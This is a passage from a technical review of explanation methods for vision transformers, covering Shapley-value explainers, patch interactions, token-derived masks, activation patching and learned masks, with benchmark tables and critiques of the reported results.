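
$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi\|_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}.$$

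The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed image, the loss is a quadratic function of the explainer's outputs. $H_{d-1}$ determines how steeply the loss rises from its minimum, and the steeper the rise, the closer outputs with nearly the minimum loss must be to the exact values. Efficiency makes the errors add up to zero, and the loss rises equally steeply in every direction that satisfies this constraint. The squared distance from the exact values is therefore exactly $2H_{d-1}$ times the excess loss. In the toy example, values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 have an excess loss of 0.0067, so their squared distance is $3 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.02$.

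For 196 patches, the factor $2H_{d-1}$ is about 11.7. An excess loss of only 0.001 therefore allows an error of 0.11, which is large when many patches share a total credit of at most one. If each patch's share is 1/196, for example, the vector of shares has a length of just 0.07. Since $\mathcal{L}^*$ is also unknown, Covert and colleagues don't use the bound to certify individual maps. In practice, the bound is useful for justifying the training and comparing explainers by their loss on new images.

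They therefore measured accuracy directly on 100 ImageNette images, using very long KernelSHAP runs as the reference. The explainer's maps correlated with the reference at nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The explainer produces maps for all ten classes in one pass, which takes 10 milliseconds, but training it took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for the MURA X-rays.

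### Results on photographs and X-rays

Covert and colleagues scored the maps on 1,000 ImageNette photographs and 1,000 abnormal X-rays from MURA. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network's layers.

| Method | ImageNette, deletion | ImageNette, insertion | MURA, deletion | MURA, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 |
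| LRP | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.551 | 0.900 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.890 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

ViT Shapley has the best score in every column, by a wide margin on deletion. Insertion scores on ImageNette differ little between methods, because the surrogate recognises most of the ten classes from a few patches, whatever order they are inserted in. ViT Shapley also had the best deletion scores with smaller and larger transformers and on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, where RISE matched it on insertion.

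The fully converged KernelSHAP maps scored even better, with a deletion score of 0.589 and an insertion score of 0.990 on the 100 images. This suggests that the advantage comes from the Shapley values themselves and that the explainer's errors reduce it.

The table's comparison with RISE is uneven. RISE and leave-one-out computed their maps by blacking out pixels, whereas the deletion and insertion tests removed patches by attention masking. RISE also used only 2,000 masks for 196 separately masked patches, which leaves its map noisy.

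The difference between methods is larger in maps for classes other than the correct one. Averaged over the nine wrong classes on ImageNette, the insertion score was 0.093 for ViT Shapley, 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. On X-rays that the classifier labeled normal, inserting patches in the order given by the map for "abnormal" produced scores of 0.580 with ViT Shapley, 0.406 with RISE and 0.169 with a random order. A radiologist could use such a map to see which areas came closest to changing the classifier's prediction, if the surrogate represents the classifier well.

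Faithfulness correlation was misleading in these tests. For the correct class, SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.703, close to ViT Shapley's 0.711, even though its deletion score of 0.942 was about the same as random. Covert and colleagues computed the correlation over patch sets of all sizes, whereas Bhatt and colleagues used sets of a fixed size. Removing more patches usually lowers the score for the correct class, and if a map's values are all positive, the summed attribution of the removed patches grows with their number. Such a map gets a high correlation simply because both quantities depend on how many patches are removed. For the wrong classes, whose scores tend to rise as patches are removed, the same effect would explain why RISE fell to −0.681 while ViT Shapley, whose values can be negative, reached 0.672. With sets of a fixed size,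 which eliminate this effect, ViT Shapley was still best overall.

In the ROAR test with retraining, several methods beat ViT Shapley until Covert and colleagues removed the position embeddings. They also ran two versions without that retraining, one measuring accuracy with the surrogate and the other with a separate network trained on randomly masked images. Accuracy fell fastest with ViT Shapley's maps in both.

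The leak through position embeddings raises accuracy whether the experimenter removes or restores the top-ranked patches, so it makes a map look worse on the deletion test and better on the insertion test. ViT Shapley came first on insertion in all four versions. However, because of the leak, its insertion win after retraining with position embeddings is weak evidence, and so is its loss on deletion.

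### Objections to the surrogate and the trained explainer

In the main tests, the same surrogate defines the Shapley values and scores the maps. If it has learned a correlation that the original classifier doesn't use, as in the example of the wolf and the snow, the maps will reflect that correlation and score higher for it. ViT Shapley's maps often highlight background, including the sky around a parachute and the face of a man holding a fish. Covert and colleagues conclude that the classifier is prone to such confounders, but the surrogate might have learned some of them while being trained to infer what the hidden patches contained.

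The ROAR version with a separate network rules out peculiarities of one surrogate's weights but not shared correlations, because that network also learned to predict classes from partly hidden images. Their experiment with a classifier trained on masked images from the start is a better check, since it needed no surrogate and the same network made the predictions, defined the game and scored the maps. ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.736, ahead of RISE at 0.793 and a random order at 0.957, so its lead doesn't depend on having a surrogate. Most classifiers in use weren't trained this way, though, and the objection still applies to them.

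A second problem is that each new classifier needs its own surrogate and explainer, and both must be trained. *Gnothi Seauton* reduces the training needed by attaching small side networks to a frozen classifier. For ViT-Base on ImageNette, this cut the explainer's trainable parameters from 105 million to 2.4 million and its training memory by 77%. Its deletion score was 0.795, slightly better (lower) than the 0.812 of a full ViT Shapley explainer in the same tests.

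That 0.812 is much worse than the original 0.691. In all six settings that both papers cover, *Gnothi Seauton* reports deletion scores for ViT Shapley that are 0.02 to 0.12 worse than those Covert and colleagues report. Differences in training or test images could explain the gap. It is safer to compare methods within one set of tests than to compare absolute numbers across papers.

Yoshikawa and colleagues avoid training an explainer for each new task. They fine-tune two copies of CLIP to classify ImageNet images, and train the second to reproduce KernelSHAP maps as well. They then subtract the first copy's weights from the second's. Adding 0.7 times this difference to a CLIP classifier for another task lets it produce such maps too. Across ten new datasets, the average overlap with the top ten KernelSHAP patches rose from 0.076 to 0.279, while accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.6%.

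Part of the gain depends little on the individual image. A weight difference learned from maps of the wrong images still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch. The model had apparently learned where important patches usually are. The method also changes the classifier it explains and works only if all the models started from the same weights.

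Su and Luo (2026) have a lower opinion of ViT Shapley. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, they introduce BiCAM, which combines attention with gradients and keeps negative contributions. They leave ViT Shapley out of their faithfulness comparison because it "achieves only 0.294 on the 10-class ImageNette". BiCAM scores 0.382 on ImageNet.

Their score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The insertion score is the area under the curve when patches disappear from least to most important, and the deletion score is the area for the opposite order. For ViT Shapley on ImageNette, Covert and colleagues' figures give $0.985 - 0.691 = 0.294$. The number almost certainly comes from their table, where it is the best result. The same subtraction gives 0.188 for LRP, 0.117 for RISE and 0.058 for attention rollout.

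In Su and Luo's tests on ImageNet, LRP scores 0.340 and rollout 0.269, both far higher than on ImageNette. The removal method may partly explain this. Su and Luo set patches to zero, while a surrogate still recognises the ten ImageNette classes with most patches removed, which keeps the two curves close together. But the number of classes and the classifiers also differ, and the surrogate's attention masking doesn't always produce low scores. With the same masking, ViT Shapley's difference on the MURA X-rays is 0.664. The figure of 0.294 is therefore no evidence that BiCAM's maps are more faithful. A fair comparison would score both methods on the same images and classifier, and remove patches in the same way.

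Su and Luo also report that the explainer couldn't scale to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This limitation is more serious, since Covert and colleagues tested the explainer on at most 37 classes.

### Interactions between patches

Shapley values divide an interaction without showing that it exists. The Shapley interaction index measures it separately. For patches $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of other visible patches, let

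$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is the joint effect of adding both patches minus their two separate effects. The index averages it over all sets $T$, again giving each size equal weight:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|T|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(T).$$

For A and B, $\Delta$ is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$ whether or not C is visible, so the index is −0.8. It is negative because the patches are redundant, meaning either one makes the other unnecessary. If the classifier needed both, the index would be +0.8. HSIC interactions can't distinguish these two cases. The exclusive or, in which both patches have a Shapley value of zero, has an index of −1.6.

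Adding pair terms can also make the explanation exact. For every mask, the toy classifier's score equals 0.1, plus 0.8 if A is visible, plus 0.8 if B is visible, minus a pair term of 0.8 if both are. Real networks also have interactions among three or more patches, but explanations with pair terms still fitted the scores much better than Shapley values alone across the machine-learning applications that Muschalik and colleagues tested.

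Redundancy also means that the patches with the highest Shapley values may be a poor set to keep together. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) show this with images of four handwritten digits, where the correct answer is the sum of the digits with repeats counted once. After one 2 is visible, a second 2 adds nothing, however high its individual score. Their method, MoXI, adds one patch at a time, choosing the patch with the largest sum of its own effect and its interaction with the patches already visible.

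When the classifier was shown only 4% of the patches (about eight of 196) from ImageNet photographs it had labelled correctly, its accuracy was 90% with the patches MoXI selected, 25% with those that had the highest Shapley values, and 4% with those selected by attention rollout. MoXI's higher accuracy is unsurprising because it directly maximises the quantity this test measures, but the size of the gap shows how badly patches can perform as a group when they are chosen by their individual rankings. In a photograph of a duck, MoXI selected patches of the sea as well as the bird, while the Shapley map highlighted only the bird.

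### Words and patches in CLIP

CLIP gives one similarity score to an image and a text, so a map of the image alone can't show which words match which patches. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) address this in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, FIxLIP, treats image patches and text tokens as players in one game. It fits the similarity $v(M)$ for each mask $M$ with a constant, a term for each token and a term for each pair:

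$$\hat v(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}.$$

FIxLIP minimises the average squared error over masks that show each token independently with probability $p$. The pair terms of the best fit are weighted Banzhaf interactions, and $p = 0.5$ gives the ordinary version, which weights all masks equally. Raising $p$ keeps the masked inputs closer to normal ones, an adjustment that Shapley weights don't allow.

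The choice of $p$ changes the credit that redundant patches receive. To get one number per token, FIxLIP adds $p$ times the token's pair terms to the token's own term. In the three-patch example, A then gets $0.8 - 0.8p$, which is 0.56 at $p = 0.3$, 0.4 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.24 at $p = 0.7$. A gets less credit when most of the image is visible because B then usually makes A unnecessary.

Independent masks also save computation. CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts need 2,000 encoder runs but yield a million similarity scores. This made the calculation 5 to 20 times faster than estimating Shapley interactions. However, 196 patches and 30 text tokens still form 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues suggest computing only the pairs among the 72 patches and text tokens with the largest individual effects.

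They tested whether the explanations connect each word to the right picture by joining four ImageNet images into one and naming up to four of the objects in the text. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
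| FIxLIP, weighted Banzhaf | 0.78–0.83 | 0.81–0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shapley values fail with four objects because each patch has only one value, regardless of which word it matches. The test also assumes that CLIP connects the words and pictures correctly, so it partly measures plausibility. XCLIP, a method that models only pairs of one word and one patch, scored highest on this test but ranked tokens poorly in the insertion and deletion tests. FIxLIP did well on both kinds of test. In the insertion and deletion tests, $p = 0.7$ worked best while at least half of the input remained, and $p = 0.3$ worked best once less than half remained, as expected from the masks used for each version.

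Some of the interactions reveal accidental matches. In one caption, the word "doll" had its strongest link to a patch of the photograph showing the printed word "dollar". *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes Shapley interactions between words and patches, describes a similar case in a model that answers questions about images. The model was highly confident in its answer, but the interactions behind it linked words about the background to unrelated patches instead of to the subject of the question.

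## Building masks and interventions from the transformer's own tokens

RISE's grid ignores the content of the image, so one cell may contain part of a dog's head and part of the sofa behind it. RISE also needs thousands of runs to average out the effects of the other cells. In a trained transformer, patches of the same object tend to develop similar tokens, so the tokens carry information about which patches belong together. ViT-CX and Transformer Input Sampling use these tokens to choose which regions to hide. A newer method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), inserts the tokens themselves into a run of the network on a blank image.

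Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how much the choice of regions matters. They split RISE into its components and tested over 300 combinations of regions, masks and scoring formulas on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. Their quality measure resembles the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points. Replacing grid cells with superpixels raised this score from 15.8 to 18.0 with RISE's formula and from 15.0 to 17.4 with LIME's. On the grid, the RISE, LIME and SHAP formulas differed by only 1.2 points.

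The formula's small effect is expected, because RISE and equally weighted LIME rank patches in the same order given enough masks that keep or hide each patch by a fair coin flip. But with only 50 random masks, RISE's formula scored 16.0, while the LIME and SHAP formulas scored 6.8. A linear fit with a weight for each of 49 regions plus a constant has 50 unknowns, so 50 masks provide no extra data to average out the noise.

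### ViT-CX: masks from patch tokens

*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds masks from the content of the patch tokens rather than the attention they receive. For ViT-B/16, the method has five steps.

1. Take the 196 patch tokens from the last transformer block. Each is a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Arrange the tokens in their 14 by 14 grid. Each of the 768 vector positions then gives one map of the image. Enlarge the maps to full size and rescale them to values between 0 and 1, so that they can serve as soft masks.
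3. Merge masks that are nearly the same, and use the average of each group as one mask.
4. Multiply the image by each mask, add noise to the hidden parts and record the class score.
5. Give each pixel the average score of the masks that show it, weighted by how strongly they show it.

The 768 masks are highly redundant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 across ImageNet's validation images. Independent random values between 0 and 1 would give about 0.75 because none are negative, but the masks are still far more alike than those from ResNet-50. Merging leaves an average of 63 masks per image.

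Masks that follow an object's outline aggravate the silhouette problem. In one photograph, a mask hid a goldfish and showed the background, but the black area had the shape of a fish. The classifier still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. Xie and colleagues break up such silhouettes with noise and then correct for the effect of the noise itself:

$$s_i = f(X \odot M_i + \epsilon_i) + \big[f(X) - f(X + \epsilon_i)\big], \qquad \epsilon_i = (1 - M_i) \odot Z.$$

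Here $f$ is the class score of an image, $X$ is the original image, $M_i$ is a mask and $Z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The factor $1 - M_i$ puts most of the noise on the hidden pixels. In the goldfish example, noise reduced the probability to 0.005, and the corrected score was 0.012. A mask that showed the fish had a corrected score of 0.993.

### Causal overdetermination and uneven coverage

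An effect is causally overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. Patches A and B in the three-patch classifier are an example. Xie and colleagues use the term because a transformer can often recognise an object from any of several small groups of patches. On 20.95% of ImageNet's validation images, the average score across ViT-B's masks was above 0.9.

In such cases, simply adding up the scores of the masks that show a pixel gives a misleading map. Let $\bar s$ be the average score of the $K$ masks, and let $\rho(x)$ be the average visibility of pixel $x$ across them. The sum then splits into two parts:

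$$\sum_i s_i M_i(x) = \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,M_i(x) + \bar s K \rho(x).$$

If nearly every mask scores close to 1, the first part is small and the second part dominates, so the map mostly shows how often each pixel was visible. ViT-CX divides the sum by $\rho(x)$, which makes the second part the same for every pixel.

Suppose the three-patch classifier is tested with three masks. The first shows A and C, the second shows B and C, and the third shows only C. Their scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Summing the scores for each patch gives 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.9 for C, so C ranks first even though it is irrelevant. Dividing each sum by the number of masks that show the patch gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.63. RISE needs this correction less because its random masks show all pixels about equally often.

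The correction can't separate patches that always appear together. If A and C both appear in one mask and no others, both get 0.9. Masks that follow objects can therefore spread credit over a whole object when the classifier uses only part of it. The resulting map would do well in the pointing game without being more faithful.

### Transformer Input Sampling: dropping tokens instead of painting pixels

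Englebert, Stassin and colleagues introduced Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023). TIS also derives its masks from the tokens, but it hides patches by dropping their tokens.

1. Collect the patch tokens from all 12 layers. Each patch then has $12 \times 768 = 9{,}216$ numbers, and each number gives a map over the 196 patches.
2. Group the 9,216 maps into 1,024 clusters with k-means, which assigns each map to the nearest cluster average.
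3. For each cluster average, select the 98 patches with the highest values.
4. Drop the other 98 tokens, run the transformer on the rest and record the class score.
5. Score each patch by its average class score over the masks that keep it.

Englebert and colleagues found good results with as few as 128 masks and little gain beyond 1,024. However, the masks depend on the network's activations, so the gaps left by the dropped tokens may outline the object.

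TIS maps can also mislead when the class being explained has a very low probability. ViT-B labelled a photograph of a kite (the bird) "bald eagle" with a probability of 0.998, and the map for "kite" highlighted the background. Class probabilities add up to one, so hiding the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle" and can raise that of "kite". With raw class scores instead of probabilities, the map highlighted the bird but was less specific to one class.

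### Results against RISE and attention-based methods

Both groups tested DeiT-B on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives their scores, and those from Englebert and colleagues use mean-coloured pixels as the baseline. TAM (Transition Attention Maps) combines attention across layers with gradients.

| Method | Deletion, Xie | Insertion, Xie | Deletion, Englebert | Insertion, Englebert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
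| TIS | – | – | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| ViT-CX | 0.211 | 0.802 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| RISE | 0.366 | 0.759 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| TAM | 0.240 | 0.747 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Attention rollout | 0.406 | 0.642 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

ViT-CX beats RISE on deletion in tests by both Xie and colleagues, who introduced ViT-CX, and Englebert and colleagues. On insertion and the pointing game, ViT-CX beats RISE only in Xie and colleagues' tests. They report pointing game scores of 86.9% for ViT-CX and 71.8% for RISE, while Englebert and colleagues report 70.0% and 76.6%. The two groups may have used different trained weights, and they removed pixels differently in the tests.

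On ViT-B, Xie and colleagues report deletion and insertion scores of 0.161 and 0.620 for ViT-CX, and 0.234 and 0.581 for RISE. With the mean-coloured baseline, the deletion and insertion scores on ViT-B are 0.10 and 0.52 for TIS, and 0.16 and 0.46 for RISE. Englebert and colleagues' ViT-B results for ViT-CX are unreliable because the differences they list don't match the insertion and deletion scores beside them.

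TIS also scores worse than integrated gradients on ViT-B when the tests use blurred pixels, with 0.39 on deletion and 0.66 on insertion, against 0.31 and 0.69 for integrated gradients. In one example, integrated gradients removed scattered pixels all over a bird and quickly lowered the class score, although a person could still recognise the bird.

Tests of ViT-CX's components give better evidence for masks built from tokens. When 5,000 random masks replaced its own 70 and everything else stayed the same, deletion on DeiT-B worsened from 0.211 to 0.323 and insertion from 0.802 to 0.734. The time per image rose from 1.2 to 78 seconds. Omitting the noise correction gave a deletion score of 0.281 and an insertion score of 0.742, and omitting the coverage correction gave 0.303 and 0.727. The comparison between TIS and ViT-CX is less informative about token dropping, because the two methods also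 differ in the number of masks and the layers they use.

Masks that depend on the image make the maps less stable. Englebert and colleagues added slight noise to the images and measured the largest relative change in each map. For ViT-B, this change was 0.156 with TIS and 0.009 with RISE, whose masks don't depend on the network's activations.

### Moving activations into a blank image

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines activation patching as replacing part of a network's activity at an intermediate layer with activity from another run. Activation patching is a standard tool for studying language models, and *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score image patches. The word "patching" refers to replacing activations, not to image patches.

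CAAP asks how much support for a class the network can draw from a few tokens of the photograph when everything else is blank.

1. Run the classifier on the photograph $x$ and on a white image $x_0$, and store the activations of all tokens in every layer.
2. For each patch, select the 3 by 3 block of tokens centred on it, written $S$.
3. In the white image's run, replace the activations of this block with those from the photograph, from the first layer to two-thirds of the network's depth. In a network with 24 layers, this means layers 1 to 16.
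4. Recompute the class token, which now attends to nine tokens from the photograph and to white-image tokens everywhere else. After the last replaced layer, the nine tokens also go through the remaining layers as usual.
5. Record the probability of the class as the score of the central patch.

With $h_\ell(\cdot)_S$ for the activations of the tokens in $S$ at layer $\ell$, and $c^*$ for the mixed run, the replacement is

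$$h_\ell(c^*)_S = h_\ell(x)_S, \qquad h_\ell(c^*)_{\neg S} = h_\ell(x_0)_{\neg S}, \qquad \ell \le \lceil 2L/3 \rceil.$$

Izadi and colleagues speed this up by giving every patch its own copy of the class token and preventing the copies from attending to one another. A complete map then takes one ordinary run on the photograph and one larger run with all the copies, plus a run on the white image that can be reused for every photograph.

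The method reduces the redundancy problem because it adds evidence instead of removing it. In the three-patch classifier, showing A alone reveals its effect, although hiding A alone doesn't. Pasting A's pixels into a white image would be enough to reveal that effect, but a pasted patch loses its surroundings. Izadi and colleagues move activations instead because a token from the photograph's run has already combined its patch's content with information from other patches.

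### CAAP's results and ablations

The main comparison covers four large transformers and 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Libra IxG+ is a gradient method with corrections for transformers. Pixel insertion pastes the same 3 by 3 block into a white image and runs the classifier normally.

| Method | ViT-L | CLIP-L | DINOv2-L | DeiT3-L |
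|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Pixel insertion | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ViT-CX | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Libra IxG+ | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

CAAP leads on three of the four models, and Libra IxG+ leads on DeiT3-L. CAAP's advantage over RISE comes mostly from deletion. On CLIP-L, their insertion scores are almost equal (0.759 for CAAP and 0.758 for RISE), but CAAP has the better deletion score (0.344 against 0.526). RISE is slightly ahead overall on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers often get wrong, with 0.23 against 0.20 on ViT-B. Izadi and colleagues did not include TIS in the comparison.

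The differences in the pixel-insertion row are calculated from the paper's separate insertion and deletion scores. The paper lists smaller differences for this method. For CLIP-L, it lists 0.15, but its insertion score of 0.753 minus its deletion score of 0.439 is 0.314. With the calculated values, pixel insertion beats both RISE and ViT-CX on three models, so much of CAAP's lead over those methods may come from showing small blocks on a blank background. Moving activations adds a further 0.17 on ViT-L but only 0.02 on DeiT3-L.

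In ablations on the same four models, inserting only one token gave the worst results, which supports using the 3 by 3 block. White, black, mean-coloured and noisy blank images gave similar scores. When Izadi and colleagues replaced activations up to successively deeper layers, the results were best at intermediate depths. They found that tokens attended mainly within their own object in the early and middle layers, while attention from object to background increased later. Attention weights are incomplete evidence, but the scores by depth also suggest that tokens from late layers are less useful for locating the image regions that drive a prediction.

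CAAP doesn't entirely avoid unfamiliar input. The later layers were never trained on a combination like nine tokens from a photograph among white-image tokens, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the activations differ from their normal distribution. The method's insensitivity to the blank image's colour is reassuring, but all the blank images share this problem.

### Whether a deep token still represents its location

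ViT-CX, TIS and CAAP all assume some link between a token and its place in the image, but they depend on it to different degrees. ViT-CX and TIS use deep tokens only to choose masks, which they then test on the input. If a token has lost its link to its location, the masks become less useful, but the scores still reflect which parts of the image were visible or hidden. CAAP relies on the link more directly because it scores the token itself and assigns that score to the patch underneath.

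Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested how long the tokens at a location control the effect of what was visible there. They paired each image with a version that lacked one cue, such as the background of a bird photograph. At each layer in turn, they replaced the tokens at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. They then measured how much of the cue's effect on the class score this removed:

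$$W_\ell = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{\ell,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the raw class score for the original image, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ is the score without the cue, and $z_{\ell,c}$ is the score after the replacement at layer $\ell$. If these scores are 8, 5 and 6, the replacement removes two-thirds of the cue's effect.

For ViT-B/16, $W_\ell$ fell to a low level and stayed there in 93.1% of the tested pairs on Waterbirds and 89.4% on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. This happened at a median of 0.57 of the network's depth on Waterbirds and 0.62 on UrbanCars, slightly before CAAP's cutoff at two-thirds. In most pairs, the difference between the two runs started to spread to other tokens before the replacement lost its effect.

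CAAP replaces all the layers up to its cutoff, so it also captures information that reaches the class token early. A low $W_\ell$ doesn't prove that the original tokens have lost the cue, because other patch tokens may also contain the information, or the class token may already have collected it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) is relevant to the second possibility, though its transformer counted objects instead of classifying them. Exchanging the class token between images with one and two objects changed the count as expected only in the final layers, which suggests that the class token determined the answer late, at least in that network.

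In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the classifier's output layer to each patch token to see what it contained. For CLIP-type models, they compared each token with a text naming the class. They calculated the share of images in which the object's tokens scored higher for the correct class than the background's tokens. This share was 98.4% for ViT-B/16 and 63.5% for DINOv2-L, but 4.3% for CLIP-L and 1.4% for DeiT-S. In the last two models, the background tokens usually scored higher for the object's class than the object's own tokens did.

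A model can produce reversed maps and still classify well. Schaffer and colleagues prove this for a small one-layer transformer that can compute the optimal answer with many different weights. A number $\alpha$ scales what the class token collects from the patch tokens. If $\alpha$ is positive, the object's tokens score higher on average, and if it is $-1$ or less, the background's tokens do. As $|\alpha|$ grows, the difference disappears. The class scores are the same in every case because attention can reverse or rescale a token's content before the class token receives it.

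CAAP's results on CLIP-L illustrate the difference between reading a token and testing its effect. In the pointing game, the highest point of CAAP's map fell on the object in 74.2% of images, although decoding CLIP-L's tokens directly usually highlights the background. The classifiers may have had different output layers, and the pointing game measures plausibility. Even so, a token can contribute to a class prediction through attention even if applying the output layer directly to that token doesn't predict the class. Schaffer and colleagues' findings therefore count against maps that decode individual tokens, but they don't refute activation patching.

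Tokens that store information about the whole image are a more direct problem for CAAP. Large transformers tend to create them in uniform background areas, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons that give these tokens very large values. If CAAP inserts such a token from a patch of sky, the class probability may rise because the token contains information about the bird. The 3 by 3 blocks would spread this error to the neighbouring patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes adding empty tokens to hold such information, but CAAP also has to explain existing models that lack them.

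Stopping at two-thirds of the depth may not prevent the error. In Ma and colleagues' DINOv2-L experiment, the norms of such background tokens rose just after CAAP's cutoff at layer 16. But these tokens had attended heavily to the class token before the cutoff, which gave them access to information from the whole image.

The pointing-game results are consistent with this explanation. On ViT-L, CLIP-L and DeiT3-L, CAAP's highest point fell on the object 12 to 20 percentage points more often than pixel insertion's did. On DINOv2-L, CAAP's fell on the object less often, in 41.4% of images against 52.3% for pixel insertion. Each figure has an error of about 4.4 points, and nobody has checked whether the misses coincide with the high-norm tokens. CAAP still had the better deletion score on this model, so its ranking as a whole identified pixels that mattered.

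### What input and internal interventions can show

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 when patches A and B are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding either one lowers the score by 0.8, while hiding a third patch, C, changes nothing. Pasting one patch at a time into a blank image gives 0.1 for all three, because A and B are never visible together.

Suppose C's token has collected information about both A and B by the middle of the network. Inserting this token into a blank run could give 0.9, even though C's pixels are irrelevant. Inserting A's token could also give 0.9 if it has collected information about B. The internal intervention correctly identifies tokens from which the network can obtain the answer, but it doesn't identify which part of the image the information came from. Finding that out requires changing the input.

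Input interventions can't show when the network moves information or where it stores it. Wang and Lu used their layer-by-layer measurements to correct classifiers that relied on misleading cues. In 91.0% of cases on Waterbirds and 86.7% on UrbanCars, the best layer for correcting ViT-B/16 came before $W_\ell$ collapsed. Correcting at that layer raised accuracy on the worst group of images by 8.6 and 7.0 percentage points, respectively, over the best later correction.

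An experimenter can also combine the two kinds of intervention. If CAAP gives a patch of sky a high score for "bird", the experimenter can remove the bird from the photograph, leave the patch's pixels unchanged and compute the score again. A large drop would show that the patch's token carried information about the bird.

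## Searching directly for the most influential regions

The methods so far score each region and then rank the scores. The MoXI experiments showed the weakness of this approach: eight patches that score well one by one may preserve a prediction badly as a group. Search methods optimise the group, or the order, directly. Let $U$ be the set of all regions and $v(S)$ the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. A search can look for the $k$ regions that best preserve the prediction, or for the $k$ regions whose removal best destroys it:

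$$\max_{|S|=k} v(S) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{|S|=k} v(U\setminus S).$$

The two answers can differ. In the three-patch classifier, keeping A alone preserves the prediction, but destroying it requires hiding both A and B. Trying every set is impractical, because 50 regions can form about ten billion sets of ten.

### Learned masks: Vision DiffMask

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict a small sufficient set for any image. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches gates, which are small two-layer networks that take the classifier's tokens as input. A 12-layer transformer gets 14 gates: one for the patch tokens before the position embeddings are added, one for the tokens just after, and one for each layer.

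1. For every patch, each gate reads the patch's initial token together with its token at the gate's own layer, and outputs a number.
2. During training, this number controls a random draw between 0 and 1. The distribution, called Hard Concrete, often returns exactly 0 but still allows the training procedure to compute gradients.
3. The method multiplies the 14 values for each patch to get $z_i$, so a single zero hides the patch.
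4. It replaces the hidden patches with a learned vector $\mathbf{b}$, the same for every image, and runs the classifier on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i = z_i\mathbf{x}_i + (1-z_i)\mathbf{b}$.

Training looks for gate parameters $\phi$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}$ that hide as many patches as possible while keeping the class probabilities close to the original ones:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\mathbf{b}} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \#\{i : z_i \neq 0\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbf{y}\,\|\,\hat{\mathbf{y}}) \le m.$$

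Here $\mathbf{y}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ are the class probabilities for the full and the masked image. A multiplier on the KL term, adjusted during training, enforces the limit $m$. The constraint covers all classes, not only the top one, so the masks tend to keep every prominent object in photographs with several objects.

Nalmpantis and colleagues tested the masks on a task with a known solution. They trained a transformer to count the red cells in a 3 by 3 grid of coloured cells, which it did with 100% accuracy. The count can be worked out from either the red cells alone or all the other cells, so a correct mask should mark one of these two sets. In the examples they show, Vision DiffMask did this consistently, while attention rollout and two gradient-based methods sometimes failed.

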